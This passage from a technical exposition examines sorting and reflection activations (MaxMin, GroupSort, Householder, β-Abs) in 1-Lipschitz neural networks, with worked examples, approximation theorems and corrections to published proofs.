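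If the values lie between −m and m, the biases of different pairs must differ by more than 2m, since one pair may contain −m while another contains m. Anil and colleagues require only a difference of at least m, which is too small. For example, with m = 3, adding 4 to only the first pair turns (−3, 1, 3, 0) into (1, 5, 3, 0), and sorting mixes the two pairs. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (Cohen, Huster and Cohen, 2019) uses the correct spacing. For 256 pairs with values between −3 and 3, the biases have to span more than 1,500. The construction proves what FullSort can represent, but training is unlikely to arrive at such biases.

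For the other direction, Anil and colleagues use bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps those in the wrong order. Comparisons that share no value can take place in the same MaxMin layer:

| Step | Positions compared | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (3, −1, 0.5, 2) |
| Layer 1 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | (3, −1, 2, 0.5) |
| Layer 2 | 2 with 3 | (3, 2, −1, 0.5) |
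| Layer 3 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | (3, 2, 0.5, −1) |

Between layers, a permutation matrix, which meets both norm limits, puts the values to be compared next to each other. Layer 2 should leave the first and last values in place, so a large difference in their biases keeps them from swapping. Sorting n values this way takes up to n layers.

MaxMin and FullSort networks can therefore represent the same functions on a bounded set, but MaxMin networks can need more layers. FullSort finds every ranked value of its input, from largest to smallest, in one layer. Zhang and colleagues proved that under the maximum-norm limit, a MaxMin network needs more than log₂ d layers to find any one of these values among d inputs. For example, with 1,024 inputs between 0 and 1, a ten-layer MaxMin network of any width will, for some set of inputs, be wrong about the largest value by at least 1/4. A depth proportional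 to log₂ d is enough, so bubble sort uses far more layers than necessary.

### Folding space

All these activations can be pictured as folding the input space. Taking the absolute value of one coordinate folds the plane along an axis, so that the negative half lands on the positive half. Rotating the input first moves the crease to any other line through the origin, and adding a bias shifts it away from the origin. MaxMin folds along the diagonal where the two values are equal. The point (0.5, 2) lies above the diagonal and lands on its mirror image, (2, 0.5).

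Folding does not stretch or shrink the paper, so two points on the same side of the crease stay the same distance apart and the gradient keeps its length. Two points on opposite sides move closer together or keep their distance. Mirror images land on the same spot, so the network must give them the same output unless their values differ in other units of the layer.

Repeated folds produce complicated functions from few units. Folding the line at 0, shifting it left by 1 and folding again gives ||x| − 1|, a W-shaped curve with four pieces. The inputs −1.7, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.7 all map to 0.7. The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the three corners. Each further fold can double the number of pieces. Anil and colleagues give a two-dimensional example, a surface made of two square pyramids. Three folds reduce it to a sloping plane, which the last linear layer can compute.

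### Recovering ReLU and maxout

Pairing a value with a constant zero gives

MaxMin(x, 0) = (ReLU(x), −ReLU(−x)).

Applying MaxMin to x and 0 and keeping only the first output, the larger one, gives ReLU. Keeping both outputs and changing the sign of the second gives concatenated ReLU, which passes on the positive and negative parts of x separately. Applying MaxMin to x and ax, where a is between 0 and 1, and keeping the larger output gives leaky ReLU, which has slope a for negative inputs. Maxout, which outputs the largest value in each group of k, is GroupSort on the same groups followed by a linear layer that keeps the first (largest) entry of each.

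Anil and colleagues present these as conversions for networks without a norm limit, where GroupSort networks can compute everything that ordinary ReLU or maxout networks can because the weights can be any size. The steps that produce ReLU and select the maximum have norm one, so they are also possible under the limit. But the pair (x, ax) exceeds the spectral-norm limit, because its weights have length √(1 + a²).

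The construction also shows why ReLU passes no gradient to x when x is negative. MaxMin puts the constant zero first, so the gradient from the first output flows back to that constant, where it has no further effect. The conversion doesn't work in reverse, as Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2020) note in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*. An unconstrained ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers as y + ReLU(x − y), but these weights exceed the limit.

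### Choosing the group size

Larger groups make a network more compact. Tanielian and colleagues show that a network with groups of k needs about logₖ m extra layers to take the maximum of m functions. For 64 functions, that is six layers with pairs, three with groups of four and two with groups of eight. They also trained depth-four networks with group sizes from 2 to 10 to fit a curve with 64 straight pieces, and the largest error fell as the groups grew. The task was easy, with one input and unlimited training data. Anil and colleagues found the same advantage on their cone-shaped functions in high dimensions. Shallow FullSort networks fitted these easily, while MaxMin networks needed more depth.

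However, Anil and colleagues found that FullSort was often harder to train than MaxMin. This is probably because sorting changes which unit feeds each weight in the next layer. With FullSort on 512 units, a weight can receive its value from any of them, rather than from one of two as with MaxMin, so its role may differ greatly between training examples.

Cohen and colleagues came to a similar view from their experiments, that larger groups allow more complex functions while more groups make optimisation easier. On MNIST, their best networks had two layers and groups of ten for maximum-norm perturbations, and four layers and pairs for Euclidean perturbations. Depth and norm changed along with group size, so these results don't isolate the effect of group size. Chernodub and Nowicki kept to pairs on the grounds that larger groups would tie too many units together and cause overfitting. Cohen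 and colleagues saw no overfitting in any experiment, which counts against that reason.

Computing time is a weaker reason to use small groups. Sorting n values in groups of k takes on the order of n·log k operations, and Anil and colleagues found that this added little to the total training time on a GPU. MaxMin can be as fast as ReLU with a custom routine. Without one, a program can compute the larger and smaller values separately, which takes about twice as much computation as a maxout layer.

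Zhang and colleagues considered full sorting too computationally demanding for their networks, which sort the whole layer separately for every unit. They avoided sorting by fixing the weights on the sorted values as a geometric series, for example 0.5 for the largest, 0.25 for the second largest and so on. If the values are not negative, training can randomly set each one to zero with probability one half and take the maximum. The maximum is the largest value half the time, the second largest a quarter of the time and so on, so its average equals the weighted sum.

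In a convolutional network, a layer's output is a stack of images called channels, and MaxMin usually pairs channels. At each position, it compares the values in the two paired channels. The network that Prach and Lampert trained on CIFAR-10 starts with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values, so its first activation makes 32 comparisons at each of 1,024 positions. Pairing neighbouring positions within a channel would also preserve the gradient's norm, but the result would depend on whether an object sits at an odd or an even position. If the convolutions mix all channels, the choice of pairs matters little, because training can adapt the filters to any fixed pairing. The number of channels must be even, or a multiple of k for groups of size k.

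## Reflection activations: Householder and absolute value

MaxMin folds the plane along its diagonal, and the absolute value folds it along an axis. Folding along any other line through the origin also preserves the gradient's norm, so the network can learn which line to use. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) introduces the Householder activation, which is based on this idea. It also proves that any activation with orthogonal pieces must fold its input.

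### The Householder activation

Let v be a vector of length one, perpendicular to a hyperplane through the origin. The activation is

σ(z) = z if vᵀz > 0,
σ(z) = (I − 2vvᵀ)z if vᵀz ≤ 0.

The number vᵀz is the signed distance from z to the hyperplane. Subtracting (vᵀz)v from z moves it onto the hyperplane, and subtracting the same vector again moves it to its mirror image on the other side. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (1, −2), the signed distance is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the activation adds 2v and returns (2.2, −0.4). The input and output both have length √5.

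A single formula covers both cases:

σ(z) = z − (vᵀz)v + |vᵀz|v.

The activation takes the absolute value of the component along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. If z is a single number and v = 1, it is the ordinary absolute value. The output equals z + 2·ReLU(−vᵀz)v, so a residual layer with one ReLU unit can compute it.

On the hyperplane vᵀz is zero, so both cases return z and the function is continuous. Its Jacobian is I on one side and I − 2vvᵀ on the other. The second matrix is symmetric, and its square is

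I − 4vvᵀ + 4v(vᵀv)vᵀ = I,

because vᵀv = 1. It is therefore its own inverse and its own transpose, which makes it orthogonal. The last step fails if v does not have length one. With vᵀv = 1.1, for instance, the reflected side would stretch the direction of v by a factor of 1.2 and break the 1-Lipschitz limit. An implementation that trains v directly has to rescale it after every update.

### Why the pieces must be reflections

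Suppose that a function equals Q₁z on the side of the hyperplane where vᵀz is positive and Q₂z on the other side, where Q₁ and Q₂ are two different orthogonal matrices. The theorem of Singla and colleagues is that this function is continuous if and only if

Q₂ = Q₁(I − 2vvᵀ).

One direction is quick. If the equation holds, the two pieces differ by 2Q₁v(vᵀz), which is zero on the hyperplane.

For the other direction, let R = Q₁ᵀQ₂, which is also orthogonal. Continuity requires Q₁z = Q₂z on the hyperplane, so R fixes every vector in it. Since R preserves lengths and angles, Rv is a unit vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, so it must be v or −v. If Rv were v, R would be the identity and Q₁ would equal Q₂. So when Q₁ and Q₂ differ, Rv = −v, and therefore R = I − 2vvᵀ.

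The published proof derives the same result algebraically. Q₂ must have the form Q₁(I + λvvᵀ), and orthogonality allows only λ = 0, which would make the matrices equal, or λ = −2.

The proof needs only a small patch of the border, because the vectors in any such patch span the hyperplane. It also works for pieces with added constants, whose border need not pass through the origin. R then fixes the differences between points on the border, and the rest of the argument is the same.

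By the theorem, the function on one side of a crease and the position of the crease determine the function on the other side. Singla and colleagues point out that the determinant of the Jacobian changes sign at every crease, because a reflection has determinant −1. Regions where the function preserves orientation therefore alternate with regions where it reverses orientation. In the plane, an even number of regions must meet at any point where creases cross.

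### Sorting as a series of reflections

The same rule applies to sorting. FullSort on three values has six linear regions, one for each ordering of the values. Two neighbouring regions meet where two of the values are equal, say those in positions i and j. The unit vector v perpendicular to this border has 1/√2 in position i, −1/√2 in position j and zero elsewhere. The matrix I − 2vvᵀ is then the permutation that swaps positions i and j, so each swap of two values in GroupSort is a reflection, whatever the group size.

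MaxMin is a special case of the Householder activation. Singla and colleagues say the same of every GroupSort activation, but a single Householder activation cannot sort a group of three, because it has two linear regions and the sort has six. Three Householder activations in sequence can sort the group in descending order. The first sorts positions 1 and 2, the second sorts positions 2 and 3, and the third sorts positions 1 and 2 again. For example, the first leaves (2, 1, 3) unchanged, the second turns it into (2, 3, 1), and the third turns that into (3, 2, 1).

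Two of the three steps reflected this input. Two reflections in a row make a rotation, here by 120 degrees around the direction (1, 1, 1). So the Jacobian of a sort can be a rotation in some regions, even though every border between regions is a plane of reflection.

### A learned angle in the plane

A single vector v for a whole layer would give the layer only two linear regions. Singla and colleagues therefore split the layer into pairs, as MaxMin does, and give each pair its own vector. A layer with m values has m/2 pairs, each of which is either reflected or not, so there are 2^(m/2) possible combinations. For 64 values, that is about four billion.

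In the plane, one angle θ describes the crease. The vector v is (sin(θ/2), −cos(θ/2)), which has length one for every θ, so no rescaling is necessary. The activation leaves (z₁, z₂) unchanged if

z₁ sin(θ/2) − z₂ cos(θ/2) > 0,

and otherwise multiplies it by the matrix with rows (cos θ, sin θ) and (sin θ, −cos θ). The mirror is the line through the origin at an angle of θ/2 to the horizontal axis.

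For (1, 3) and θ = π/2, the test gives 0.71 − 2.12 = −1.41, so the activation reflects the point. The reflection matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the output is (3, 1), as with MaxMin. For θ = π, v is (1, 0), so the test value is z₁. If z₁ is not positive, the matrix changes its sign. The output is therefore (|z₁|, z₂) in both cases.

| θ | Angle of the mirror | Output for (1, 3) | Output for (−1, 3) | Equivalent activation |
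|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 45° | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | MaxMin |
| 2π/3 | 60° | (2.10, 2.37) | (3.10, 0.63) | none of the usual ones |
| π | 90° | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | absolute value of z₁ |

At θ = 2π/3, the reflection outputs new numbers instead of rearranging its inputs. It can also increase distances in the maximum norm, because the absolute entries in each row of the reflection matrix sum to |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is 1.37 at this angle and exceeds 1 unless θ is a multiple of π/2. A learned angle therefore guarantees the 1-Lipschitz bound only in the Euclidean norm, whereas sorting also guarantees it in the maximum norm.

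Backpropagation treats θ like any other parameter. If the activation reflects a point, a small increase in θ moves the output along a circle around the origin. At θ = π/2, for example, an increase of 0.01 moves the output for (1, 3) from (3, 1) to about (2.99, 1.03). If the activation leaves a point unchanged, a small change in θ has no effect on the output, so only reflected inputs contribute to the gradient for θ.

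In a convolutional network, Singla and colleagues pair each channel in the first half with the corresponding channel in the second half. Each pair of channels uses the same angle at every position in the image, so a layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values has 32,768 pairs of values but only 32 angles. A 3-by-3 convolution between two such layers has 36,864 weights, so the angles add less than 0.1% to the number of parameters. Every angle starts at π/2, which makes the activation identical to MaxMin before training.

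Learning the angles also adds little computing time. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a 5-layer network took 3.79 seconds with MaxMin and 3.86 seconds with learned angles, and a 40-layer network took 17.19 seconds with either. The largest relative difference was about 9%, at 30 layers.

### More than one crease per pair

Applying MaxMin twice is the same as applying it once, because the first application already sorts the pair. The same is true of a Householder activation with a fixed angle, but applying a second one with a different angle can fold the plane again. In an appendix, Singla and colleagues use this to build higher-order activations. With n folds, the activation can have up to 2ⁿ linear regions on each pair, but the folds have to run one after another.

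They also give a version that needs only one matrix multiplication per pair. All the creases run through the origin, so the regions are wedges, and the input's direction determines which wedge it is in. The activation of order n has 2n wedges, whose Jacobians alternate between reflections and rotations. In polar coordinates, the distance from the origin stays the same, and the output's angle is a zigzag function of the input's angle, with slopes of +1 and −1.

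After a full turn, the zigzag must return to its starting value, or the function would jump. The rising parts and the falling parts must therefore each cover 180° in total. Kawasaki's theorem in origami gives the same condition for paper to fold flat around a single point. For example, four wedges of 60°, 80°, 120° and 100° are allowed, because 60 + 120 = 80 + 100 = 180. If the first wedge starts at 0°, the output's angle falls from 0° to −60° across it, rises to 20°, falls to −100° and rises back to 0°. An input at 90° comes out at −30°.

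The condition leaves 2n − 1 free angles, compared with n for a sequence of n folds. Neither family contains the other, because a long sequence of folds can have far more than 2n regions, and two folds always produce neighbouring wedges of equal width, unlike the four wedges in the example.

Singla and colleagues found no consistent gain from Householder activations of order two over order one in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They left open whether groups of three or more values have a similar shortcut whose number of steps does not grow with the order.

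### β-Abs

In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues used fixed reflection hyperplanes instead of learned ones. Their activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of the first βd of a layer's d channels and passes the rest unchanged. With β = 0.75, it turns (−1, 2, −3, −4) into (1, 2, 3, −4).

At β = 1/2, this is the Householder activation with θ = π for every pair, if the pairs join the two halves of the layer as described above. It is also MaxMin with a 45-degree rotation before it and the opposite rotation after it, which is how Hu and colleagues relate the two activations.

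Other values of β change the number of folds. In a layer of 2,048 channels, MaxMin makes 1,024 folds at each position and β-Abs with β = 0.75 makes 1,536. At β = 0 the activation leaves every channel unchanged, and at β = 1 a channel passes through unchanged only if its learned bias keeps it positive. LipNeXt uses β = 0.75 by default, although accuracy changed by less than two percentage points across the values tested.

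Hu and colleagues call β-Abs GPU-friendly but report no timings for it. They probably call it that because it treats each value separately. The forward pass clears a number's sign, and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by +1 or −1. MaxMin has to read two channels together, but a custom routine can make it as fast as ReLU, so β-Abs may save little time.

Arithmetic precision gives a clearer reason to prefer absolute value or MaxMin to a learned angle. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds results by up to about 0.4%. Taking an absolute value or swapping two numbers involves no rounding. Reflecting at a general angle requires multiplying by cos θ and sin θ, so rounding makes the computed map only approximately orthogonal.

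The published code for β-Abs has an error that affects anyone who copies it. The function uses the image height, instead of the total number of channels, to calculate how many channels to change.

### Every learned angle is a rotated MaxMin

A Householder activation on a pair of inputs differs from MaxMin only in the line across which it reflects. This suggests that a rotation can convert one into the other, as Prach and Lampert state.

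Let T(ω) be the rotation of the plane by an angle ω, anticlockwise. MaxMin has its mirror at 45 degrees, or π/4, and the Householder activation has its mirror at θ/2. Rotating by ω = π/4 − θ/2 therefore moves the second mirror onto the first. It also moves the side that the Householder activation leaves alone onto the side where z₁ > z₂, which MaxMin leaves alone. So

σ(z) = T(−ω) MaxMin(T(ω)z).

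For θ = 2π/3, ω is −15 degrees. Rotating (1, 3) by this angle gives (1.74, 2.64), MaxMin swaps the values to (2.64, 1.74), and rotating back gives (2.10, 2.37), as in the table.

Now place the activation between two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂. Let T be the matrix that applies the right rotation to each pair. Then

W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂Tᵀ) MaxMin((TW₁)x + Tb₁) + b₂.

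TW₁ and W₂Tᵀ have the same singular values as W₁ and W₂, so the new weights remain orthonormal if the originals were, and their spectral norms remain at most one if the originals' were. A MaxMin network of the same width and depth therefore computes the same function. In fully connected networks whose weights can be any orthogonal matrices, a learned angle adds no new functions. Any improvement in accuracy must come from easier optimisation.

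Singla and colleagues correctly describe the learned angle θ as at least as expressive as MaxMin, but this leaves open whether it is more expressive. The key step in answering that is in their appendix, where they reject one design for larger groups, an orthogonal matrix followed by pairwise activations, because the network already multiplies by orthogonal matrices. The same reasoning applies to θ.

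### Limits of the argument for convolutions

In a convolutional network, all positions share the same rotation angles, so the rotation is a 1-by-1 convolution. Composing it with an orthogonal 3-by-3 convolution gives another orthogonal 3-by-3 convolution, so the argument still holds if the network can use every orthogonal convolution of that size. If each position had its own angles, the rotation would not be a convolution and the argument would fail.

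Many methods for building orthogonal convolutions cover only some of them, however. Singla and colleagues used skew orthogonal convolutions in their main experiments. Such a layer starts from a kernel P, the small array of weights that a convolution applies at every position, and computes

x + P⋆x + P⋆P⋆x/2! + P⋆P⋆P⋆x/3! + …,

where ⋆ stands for convolution. This is the exponential of P, and it is orthogonal if P is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing the convolution reverses its sign. Software cuts the series off after a few terms, so the result is orthogonal only up to a small error.

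To absorb a rotation, the layer would need a kernel whose exponential equals the rotation combined with the old layer. Adding the kernels of the two operations gives such a kernel only if their order doesn't matter, and here it usually does. The required kernel then generally covers a larger area than P, which the fixed kernel size doesn't allow. A learned angle may therefore let these networks represent more functions. Singla and colleagues compared it with MaxMin and found the clearest advantage in deep networks, but their comparison does not separate this effect from easier optimisation. A fairer test would add orthogonal 1-by-1 convolutions on both sides of each MaxMin, since these can supply any rotation.

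Other parts of a network can also block the rotation. The network of Prach and Lampert discards half the channels at the end of each main block, right after the last activation. If it keeps only one channel of a pair, the rotation after that activation would have to mix in the discarded value.

LipNeXt has two such obstacles. Each block first adds a learned number at every position, shared by all channels, which a rotation would turn into different numbers for different channels. At the end, the network computes the length of each channel over all positions, which depends on how the channels are mixed. Hu and colleagues' conclusion that MaxMin and β-Abs with β = 1/2 have the same expressive power therefore holds for the activations between freely chosen orthogonal layers, but not exactly for LipNeXt as a whole.

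### What an additional angle does to training

Two networks that can compute the same functions may still train differently. Adam, a common training algorithm, adjusts the step size of each weight separately, so its path depends on the coordinates in which the weights are written, and even a fixed rotation of those coordinates can change the result. A learned angle also lets training make the same change in two ways, by turning the reflection or by rotating the surrounding weights.

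Experiments outside classification suggest that this makes little difference. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* compares networks that remove noise from photographs, each with eight orthogonal convolutional layers. At three noise levels, learned angles and MaxMin differed by at most 0.07 decibels in image quality, while ReLU was at least 0.3 decibels worse than either. In another test, the networks had to fit a rapidly oscillating sine curve. When the weights were scaled to a spectral norm of one but not made orthonormal, the Householder and absolute value networks tended to get stuck in poor solutions.

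## Which functions sorting networks can approximate, and at what size

A MaxMin network computes |x| exactly under either norm limit. Under the maximum-norm limit, sorting networks can also come arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function, a property called universal approximation. However, the size they need can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

George Cybenko and Kurt Hornik proved around 1990 that ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but their constructions break the norm limits of 1-Lipschitz networks, as Anil and colleagues point out. For example, ten steep S-shaped units can approximate the function f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1 by a staircase. If each step rises by 0.1 over a distance of 0.001, the staircase stays within 0.1 of f, but its slope reaches 100. Dividing the output by 100 would make it 1-Lipschitz, but it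 would then rise only from 0 to 0.01. A universality proof for 1-Lipschitz networks therefore has to control the slope throughout the construction.

### The restricted Stone–Weierstrass lemma

The maximum or minimum of two 1-Lipschitz functions is also 1-Lipschitz, so both operations are useful for building more complex 1-Lipschitz functions. Anil and colleagues used this property to adapt the classical Stone-Weierstrass approximation theorem.

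Let X be a compact set with at least two points, which for a set of input vectors means closed and bounded, and let d(x, y) be the distance between two of its points. Let L be a set of 1-Lipschitz functions from X to the real numbers that meets two conditions:

- If f and g are in L, then max(f, g) and min(f, g) are in L.
- For any two different points x and y, and any numbers a and b with |a − b| ≤ d(x, y), some f in L has f(x) = a and f(y) = b.

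Then for every 1-Lipschitz function g on X and every ε > 0, some function in L is within ε of g everywhere.

The second condition, point separation, requires L to contain functions that reach the slope of 1 that the Lipschitz constraint allows. If no function in L has a slope above 0.9, none can take values at x and y that differ by d(x, y), so the lemma does not apply.

The proof first makes functions that are nowhere too high, then combines them into one that is nowhere too low.

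1. Fix a point x. For each other point y, choose a function f_y in L that equals g at both x and y. Point separation provides one, because |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

2. Elsewhere f_y may be far above g, but by continuity it is below g + ε near x and near y. These neighbourhoods cover X, and because X is compact, a finite number of them already do. Let F_x be the minimum of the corresponding functions. It is below g + ε everywhere and equals g at x.

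3. F_x may be far below g in places, but it is above g − ε near x. Doing the same for every x gives another family of neighbourhoods that cover X, and again a finite number are enough.

4. The maximum of the corresponding functions F_x is above g − ε everywhere. It is also below g + ε, because each F_x is. It belongs to L, since it uses only finitely many maxima and minima.

Compactness guarantees that the number of functions is finite but gives no bound on it. When the functions are 1-Lipschitz, f_y − g changes by at most twice the distance moved, so f_y stays below g + ε at every point less than ε/2 from y. The number of functions therefore depends on how many balls of radius ε/2 are needed to cover X, regardless of g.

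The two conditions are sufficient, but the first is not necessary, although Anil and colleagues describe both as necessary. Smooth 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, yet they do not meet the first condition, because x and −x are smooth but the larger of the two has a corner.

### A network for the maximum of two others

Theorem 3 of Anil and colleagues applies the lemma to MaxMin networks with one output. Suppose that the p-norm measures distances between inputs, with p = 2 for the Euclidean norm and p = ∞ for the maximum norm. The theorem sets two limits on the weights:

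- The first matrix satisfies ‖W₁‖_{p,∞} = 1, which means that the largest absolute entry of W₁x is at most one for every x of p-norm one, and reaches one for some x. For Euclidean inputs, the longest row of W₁ then has length one. For the maximum norm, the largest absolute row sum is one.
- In every later matrix, the largest absolute row sum is one.

On any closed and bounded set of inputs, these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

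To meet the first condition of the lemma, the proof combines two networks f and g of equal depth into one that computes their maximum. It stacks the first weight matrix of f on top of that of g, so that one layer computes the values for both. In later layers it places the two matrices in the corners of a larger one,

W = [W_f 0; 0 W_g],

where the semicolon starts a new row of blocks. The zeros keep the two computations separate and leave the row sums unchanged. The combined network ends with the pair (f(x), g(x)). MaxMin sorts this pair, and the row (1, 0) selects the maximum, or (0, 1) the minimum.

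If one network is shallower, extra layers can pass its values through unchanged, because MaxMin does nothing to a pair that is already in order. A single number can pass through as two equal copies.

A single linear layer is enough for point separation if its row may have a norm below one. The theorem as printed requires a norm of exactly one, which on the real line allows only slopes of 1 and −1. In that case, the maximum of a rising and a falling line can take the two required values.

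The stacking step fails under a spectral-norm limit because stacking two matrices of spectral norm one can produce a matrix of norm √2, so the theorem leaves that case open. The theorem does cover Euclidean perturbations, but it limits the Euclidean length of rows in the first layer and the sum of absolute values in each row of later layers. Each score of a classifier built this way is 1-Lipschitz separately, so two scores can move in opposite directions by the full size of the perturbation, and the certified radius is margin/2 instead of margin/√2. For the maximum norm, where margin/2 is the usual radius, Anil and colleagues extend the theorem to networks with several outputs.

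### Approximation by tents

A direct construction shows how large such a network needs to be. Let f be any 1-Lipschitz function on the interval from 0 to 1, and let x₁, …, x₁₁ be the grid points 0, 0.1, …, 1. At each grid point, place a tent with its peak on the graph of f and sides of slope 1 and −1, and take the maximum:

T(x) = maxᵢ (f(xᵢ) − |x − xᵢ|).

No tent rises above f, because f cannot fall faster than the side of the tent. So T ≤ f, with equality at the grid points. Any x is within 0.05 of some grid point xᵢ. Between xᵢ and x, f rises by at most 0.05 and the tent falls by at most 0.05, so

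0 ≤ f(x) − T(x) ≤ 0.1.

For f(x) = x²/2 at x = 0.55, the tent at 0.5 gives 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075 and the tent at 0.6 gives 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13. The other tents are lower, so T(0.55) = 0.13, while f(0.55) ≈ 0.151. The error is largest for a zigzag function that is 0 at every grid point and rises to 0.05 halfway between them, where T is −0.05 and the error is 0.1. Raising all the tents by 0.05 halves the guaranteed error to 0.05, and no method that uses only the values of f at the grid points can guarantee a smaller error.

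Each tent is the smaller of two lines, f(xᵢ) + (x − xᵢ) and f(xᵢ) − (x − xᵢ), so a first MaxMin layer of 22 units computes all eleven tents. Four more layers take maxima in pairs, reducing the eleven values to six, three, two and one. If any leftover value is paired with a copy of itself, these layers have 12, 6, 4 and 2 units, and the whole network has 46. Each row of every weight matrix has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1, so only the biases depend on f.

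The depth grows slowly as the error shrinks. An error of 0.001 requires 1,001 tents but only ten layers of pairwise maxima. The number of tents, however, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With d inputs between 0 and 1, the tents become f(xᵢ) − ‖x − xᵢ‖ in the maximum norm. A grid spacing of 0.1 still guarantees an error of at most 0.1, but the grid has 11ᵈ points.

| Inputs | Grid points for an error of 0.1 | Layers of pairwise maxima |
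|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | 121 | 7 |
| 4 | 14,641 | 14 |
| 10 | about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 35 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | about 10³¹⁹⁹ | 10,628 |

Each tent is now the minimum of 2d linear functions, which adds a few layers. In the Euclidean norm, the grid must also be finer by a factor of √d, because the centre of a grid cell is farther from its corners. Each tent also becomes a round cone in this norm, which a network can approximate only with many flat pieces.

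Zhang and colleagues proved that a MaxMin network under the maximum-norm limit needs depth at least proportional to d to be able to approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Their proof considers inputs whose entries are all 0 or 1. On these inputs, a MaxMin network that computes a Boolean function can be replaced by one of the same layout in which each weight row has at most one nonzero entry, 1 or −1. The maximum then acts as a logical OR, the minimum as an AND, and a sign change with a bias as a NOT. A circuit of such two-input gates with M layers and one output has fewer than 2ᴹ⁺¹ gates. Claude Shannon showed that most Boolean functions of d variables require on the order of 2ᵈ/d gates, so M must grow in proportion to d. Extra width cannot compensate, because each gate reads only two values and most of a very wide layer never reaches the output.

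### Exact representation of piecewise linear functions

Tanielian and colleagues asked which functions MaxMin networks can represent without any error. Under the limits of Theorem 3 for Euclidean inputs, the answer is every 1-Lipschitz function that consists of finitely many linear pieces. They start from a known formula. If the pieces are ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ, then

f = maxₖ min_{i ∈ Sₖ} ℓᵢ

for suitable sets S₁, …, S_M of pieces. For the W-shaped curve ||x| − 1|, which has four pieces, the formula is

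max(−x − 1, x − 1, min(x + 1, 1 − x)).

At x = 0.5 the three entries are −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the curve has height 0.5.

Taking the minima and then the maxima in pairs requires ⌈log₂ m⌉ + ⌈log₂ M⌉ sorting layers, with each logarithm rounded up. The number of sets M can be far larger than the number of pieces m. If each piece covers a convex region, such as an interval on the line, m sets are enough and the network needs at most 3m² + m − 1 units. A convex function is the maximum of its pieces, so 3m − 1 units suffice.

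These are upper bounds, and the corresponding lower bound is weak. Tanielian and colleagues count the pieces a MaxMin network on the line can produce and show that it needs at least (e/2)·ln m units for a function with m pieces. For 32 pieces, the bounds put the required size between 5 and 3,103 units. When networks of width 50 were trained on such a function, the fit improved steadily with depth and was almost perfect at depth 20, with about 1,000 units. However, the training made the weights orthonormal, and an orthonormal matrix can have row sums well above one, so the experiment tested a different family of networks from the one in the theorem.

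To approximate a general 1-Lipschitz function of d inputs, Tanielian and colleagues divide the cube into small simplices (triangles if d = 2), interpolate linearly between the corners, and represent the result exactly with a network. The network's size is of order (2√d/ε)^(d²) for d ≥ 2. The exponent is large because n grid points can produce on the order of n^(d/2) simplices, and the network's size grows with the square of that number.

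The proof has a gap, because linear interpolation can be steeper than the function it interpolates. For example, the distance from the origin is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm and equals 0, 1 and 1 at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) of a triangle. Its interpolation on that triangle is x₁ + x₂, which has slope √2, so the representation theorem does not apply to it. The cones from the previous construction avoid this problem. Replacing each cone with on the order of ε^(−(d−1)/2) flat pieces keeps every slope at 1, and the total number of pieces grows as ε^(−(3d−1)/2), which is smaller than the published bound for small ε.

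On the real line, interpolation never increases the slope, so the one-dimensional result still holds. For an error of 0.1, it guarantees a network of at most 783 units, compared with 46 for the tents. The first number is larger because the general formula allows every piece to appear in every minimum, while a tent involves only two lines.

### Three layers with FullSort

With FullSort, depth no longer has to grow with the number of inputs. Cohen and colleagues proved that networks with three weight matrices and two full sorts between them can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function in the maximum norm. Their proof uses the same kind of formula in the opposite order, a minimum of maxima. The first sort computes all the maxima at once, and the second computes the minimum.

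The W-shaped curve again serves as an example, since it is the smaller of |x + 1| and |x − 1|:

min(max(x + 1, −x − 1), max(x − 1, 1 − x)).

Let x be between −2 and 2, so that no value exceeds 3 in size.

1. The first matrix and its biases compute the four lines and add 10 to the second pair. For x = 0.5, this gives (1.5, −1.5, 9.5, 10.5).

2. The first FullSort gives (10.5, 9.5, 1.5, −1.5). The shift keeps the two groups apart, so the largest value of each group is always in position 1 or 3.

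3. The second matrix selects these two positions, and its biases remove the shift, which leaves (0.5, 1.5).

4. The second FullSort gives (1.5, 0.5), and the last matrix selects the smallest value, 0.5.

A function with a million pieces requires the same two sorts, but the first layer must hold every piece of every group. The theorem keeps depth fixed by increasing width, so networks for high-dimensional functions can still be very large.

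One step of the published proof needs a correction. To separate two points x and y, the proof uses a linear function whose coefficients are x − y divided by the largest absolute entry of that difference. If x − y = (1, 1), the coefficients are (1, 1), and their absolute sum of 2 exceeds the limit. Using only the coordinate in which x and y differ most, with coefficient 1 or −1, fixes this step, and the rest of the argument then holds.

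It is less clear whether two weight matrices and a single sort would be enough. Cohen and colleagues trained such networks on a surface made of three planes, which they call the half gable, and could not fit it closely, although a three-layer network represents it exactly. After a single sort, the last matrix applies a fixed weight to each rank, whatever the input. With a second sort, the network can discard values between the two sorts. This explains the failure but does not prove that two layers can never succeed.

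### Smooth functions need fewer parameters

The grid of tents is expensive because a 1-Lipschitz function can bend anywhere. A smoother function is more predictable between grid points. González-Sanz and colleagues worked out how much this saves for MaxMin networks. They consider functions on the cube [0, 1]^q whose smoothness is α. For a whole number α, this means that all partial derivatives up to order α stay below a fixed bound. Fractional values fall in between. For every α > 0, a MaxMin network with about

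ε^(−q/α)

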